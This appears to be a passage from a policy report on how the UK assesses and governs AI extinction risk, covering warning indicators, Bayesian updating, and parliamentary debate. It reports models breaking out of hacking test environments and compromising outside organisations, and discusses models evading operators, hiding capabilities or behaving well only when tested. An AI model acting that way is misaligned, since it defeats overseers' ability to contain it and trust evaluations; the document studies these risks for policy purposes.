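A time-bounded judgement needs an owner, a named person or body with a duty to revise it. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, government departments already own the risks in the national assessment and have to estimate their likelihood and impact. A select committee is badly placed to keep a judgement up to date because it finishes one inquiry and starts another. By November 2024 the Lords committee had moved on to the future of news and the growth of technology companies.

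The judgement also needs an expiry date, because a forecast can look ten years ahead and still need replacing after six months. The Lords committee's judgement covered ten years, but its evidence was about the models of 2023. If officials reassess cyber attacks over a two-year period because attackers adapt quickly, they have at least as much reason to review AI often.

The owner should decide in advance which evidence would change the estimate and what should happen then. Otherwise people who want to do nothing can always find a reason to dismiss the latest result, and people who are already alarmed can treat any result as confirmation. The asteroid agencies' thresholds, which link a 1 per cent chance of impact to a warning, are a good model. For AI, nobody can measure the probability directly, so the triggers have to be observable. An invented set might look like this.

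| Indicator | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The length of tasks that models can complete unaided doubles in less than four months | The owner revises the probability within 30 days |
| Control | A model breaks out of a test environment and reaches other organisations' systems | The developer reports it within three days and stops similar tests until it has fixed the fault |
| Oversight | Evaluators can no longer tell when a model is hiding what it can do | Ministers decide whether to restrict the release of such models |
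| Access | Government testers lose access to a leading model for 60 days | The owner lowers the confidence rating and assumes that capabilities have kept growing |

The last row matters because missing data can be mistaken for good news. If testers report no dangerous results for a year, the models may be safe, or the testers may not have seen them. The response should match the reliability of the indicator, so that an unreliable indicator leads to a quick review and only a reliable one leads to a burdensome restriction.

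### The indicators that exist now

In February 2024 the Lords committee found that there were no warning indicators for a rapid and uncontrollable growth in AI capabilities. The UK government had founded the AI Safety Institute three months earlier, partly to "minimise surprise" (*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*). The institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, now measures several things that could serve as indicators.

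The clearest measure is the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. The institute first found that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had dropped below five months, and the strongest models released since then have improved even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. In a year, tasks become nearly three times as long if the length doubles every eight months, and more than five times as long if it doubles every five. This is a good measure of one dangerous ability, but it doesn't show whether a model would use the ability against people's wishes.

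Evidence about control has changed quickly. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments, and its tests found no harmful or spontaneous behaviour (UK Government, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of environments built to test their hacking skills and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that some of its models had compromised three organisations. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes both cases and notes that Anthropic's models seem to have reached the internet because of a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner, not because they were trying to escape.

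These incidents were warning signs, but no law required the companies to report them. A letter to ministers, published by the UK Parliament, asked what reporting requirements applied and whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough.

The institute's access is voluntary too. In September 2026 it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from British testers. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including one from Google, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

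One indicator, signs of recursive self-improvement, may come too late to give the risk's owner any lead time. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. The institute warned the Prime Minister in a November letter that signs of this might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*, which summarised a Politico report.

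The UK therefore has far better measurements than it had in 2024, but it still has no agreed levels at which a measurement must lead to action.

### Learning from quiet years

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows that three years without an existential catastrophe are only weak evidence that fears of one were exaggerated. Some people will still treat them as proof if none has happened by February 2027.

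Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the world is "dangerous", with a hazard rate of 2 per cent a year, and a 90 per cent chance that it is "safe", with a hazard rate of 0.01 per cent. The chance of three quiet years is 0.98³, or about 94.1 per cent, in the dangerous world and 0.9999³, or about 99.97 per cent, in the safe one. After three quiet years:

chance that the world is dangerous = (0.10 × 0.941) ÷ (0.10 × 0.941 + 0.90 × 0.9997) ≈ 9.5%

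The estimate has barely moved from 10 per cent, because three quiet years are normal in both worlds. Ten quiet years would lower it to 8.3 per cent, and about 37 would halve it to 5 per cent.

Even this calculation overstates how much we can learn from quiet years, because it assumes a constant hazard rate. Three years without a catastrophe from the models of 2024 to 2026 is weak evidence about the models of 2030. The survivorship effect that complicates humanity's long record also applies here.

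Evidence about what AI systems can do, and whether people can control them, can be much more informative. Suppose evaluators run a demanding test of whether a model will evade its operators. They expect to see evasion half the time in the dangerous world and a tenth of the time in the safe one. If the model evades its operators, that is five times as likely in the dangerous world, so the assessor should multiply the odds by five:

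odds after three quiet years = 0.095 ÷ 0.905 ≈ 0.105

odds after the bad result = 0.105 × 5 ≈ 0.52

chance that the world is dangerous = 0.52 ÷ 1.52 ≈ 34%

The assessor should also update the odds after a good result. Such a result has a 50 per cent chance in the dangerous world and a 90 per cent chance in the safe one, so the assessor should multiply the odds of being in the dangerous world by 0.5 ÷ 0.9.

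| Evidence | Chance that the world is dangerous | Chance of catastrophe in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1.9% |
| Three quiet years | 9.5% | 1.8% |
| Three quiet years and a good test result | 5.5% | 1.1% |
| Three quiet years and a bad test result | 34% | 6.3% |

One good test result is as reassuring as 29 more years without a disaster, which is the strongest argument for funding tests. But a good result is informative only if it is more likely in the safe world than in the dangerous one. If a model detects that it is being tested and behaves well for that reason, a good result is equally likely in both.

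By the same reasoning, the incidents of July 2026 should raise the estimate, because models are more likely to break out of test environments in a dangerous world. But careless security would also lead to some escapes in a fairly safe world. Anthropic's misunderstanding with its partner is weaker evidence about the models than OpenAI's case, although it is evidence about how reliably companies contain them.

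### Parliament's treatment of the judgement

In November 2023, before the Lords committee reported, the UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* called a complete loss of control "the most unlikely but extreme risk". The committee largely agreed. When the House of Lords debated the committee's report in November 2024, the speakers offered no new estimate and disagreed mostly about how to respond to the existing one.

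Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, accepted that the probability might be very low, but objected that the committee had given the subject seven of its 259 paragraphs and "hoped" that concern would decline. He argued that a disaster with no second chance justified something like fire insurance. Lord Knight, a Labour peer, agreed that catastrophe was not imminent but still wanted rules for AI, as there are for medicine and defence. Baroness Stowell, who had chaired the inquiry, called for better warning indicators but thought the greatest danger was missing AI's opportunities. Lord Griffiths, a member of her committee, recalled that he had dissented at the start when an adviser urged the peers not to dwell on the negatives.

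Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied by citing three experts. Yann LeCun considered the fears ridiculous, Geoffrey Hinton thought it was time to confront the danger, and Demis Hassabis wanted a middle way. Vallance did not try to combine their views into a probability. He said that a central team was monitoring AI risks and would have to consider in the long term whether and when "autonomous harm" would emerge. He also promised binding requirements for the few companies developing the most advanced models.

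By January 2026 the government had not introduced that legislation. The head of MI5, the domestic security service, had warned of future AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". Lord Fairfax, a Conservative, opened a short debate with this warning, recorded in Hansard (2026). He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in the UK and seek an international ban. He feared there might be only about five years to act, and Baroness Cass thought there might be even less.

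Their five-year figure was a deadline for starting precautions, not a forecast of catastrophe within that time. If the precautions take a long time to put in place, the deadline can be consistent with the committee's view that catastrophe was highly unlikely before 2034. Fairfax also told peers that the head of Anthropic had put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10 to 25 per cent, without saying over what period. Baroness Bennett, a Green peer, was more sceptical about human-level AI and worried more about relying on AI systems that would fail in a power cut.

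The largest change in Parliament's approach came on 18 November 2026, when the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for Growth: Making AI Safe*. The MPs calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that good safeguards would give businesses the confidence to adopt it. But they identified ten critical weaknesses in the UK's protections, which the Society for Computers & Law lists in *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The first is that the UK has no definition of unacceptable harms and no risk thresholds. Others include no legal powers to examine models, no mandatory reporting of incidents and near misses, and weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall after release.

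The committee wants a law in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator that could pause risky training and block releases. Under its proposal, ministers would decide what level of risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies currently choose their own safety thresholds and judge whether they have met them.

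Suppose ministers adopt the Health and Safety Executive's limit for the public, a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and the institute judges that training a certain kind of system with existing controls carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction a year. The regulator would then stop the training until the developer showed that better controls cut the risk by at least nine-tenths. Ministers would also have to say whether the limit applied to each system or to all of them together. If ten companies each ran a separate risk of 1 in 10,000, the total would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

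The institute's estimate is the hard part because nobody can check it against past cases. A workable law would probably rely on observable thresholds, such as whether a model can copy itself to other computers without permission. Ministers would still need some view of what probability is acceptable before they could choose those thresholds.

### Evidence, values and politics

Twelve days after the MPs reported, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told another Commons committee that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He read from the AI Security Institute's letter, quoted in LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The institute believed, though it remained "highly uncertain", that AI's capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much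 more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Unlike the Lords committee, the institute was open about its low confidence. But "could" does not give a probability, the quoted passages give no date, and harm from poorly controlled AI may be far smaller than extinction. The letter therefore does not replace the committee's ten-year judgement, but it does weaken the basis for it. In 2024 the peers could point out that no existing system had the abilities an existential threat would require. By late 2026 government testers had measured rapid growth in one of those abilities, companies had admitted failures of containment, and the Alan Turing Institute saw a realistic possibility of superintelligence within five years.

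An assessor who started with the committee's view should now give a higher probability for the same ten-year window, although this evidence does not show how much higher. The committee's separate claim about three years still looks sound, because only two months of that period remain.

Parliament's tone has changed more than its values. Strasburger and Stowell already disagreed in 2024 about how much to give up to avoid a remote disaster, and no measurement can settle that. The MPs' demand that ministers state an acceptable level of risk and answer for it is new. Until ministers do so, it will be hard to tell whether a minister who rejects a precaution thinks the danger is small or is willing to accept a large one.

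Political events have also made AI more prominent, for reasons only partly connected to extinction. In late November an attack that seems to have used AI tools forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. This is good evidence that criminals or hostile states can misuse AI, but weak evidence that AI will escape human control. The political signals are also not all independent. ControlAI, a campaign group, helped Fairfax prepare his speech and drafted a bill to ban superintelligence, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September. Sobel also chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called for broader AI legislation in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*. Each proposal needs judging on its merits, but three calls for action from overlapping groups are weaker evidence than three from unconnected groups.

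Burnham's response comes closer to giving the risk an owner. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he wants the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's 2027 presidency, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. The compact would commit governments to keeping AI under human control, making developers open about risks, letting independent experts check their work, and keeping AI away from people who would misuse it. G20 leaders are due to meet in November 2027, nine months after the committee's three-year period ends, and Burnham has accepted that this is too long to wait before acting.

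The Cabinet committee could start by replacing the 2024 judgement before 2 February 2027. The new statement would give a probability for a new ten-year period, a confidence rating and an expiry date, perhaps six months away. It would also list the test results that would lead ministers to revise it sooner.
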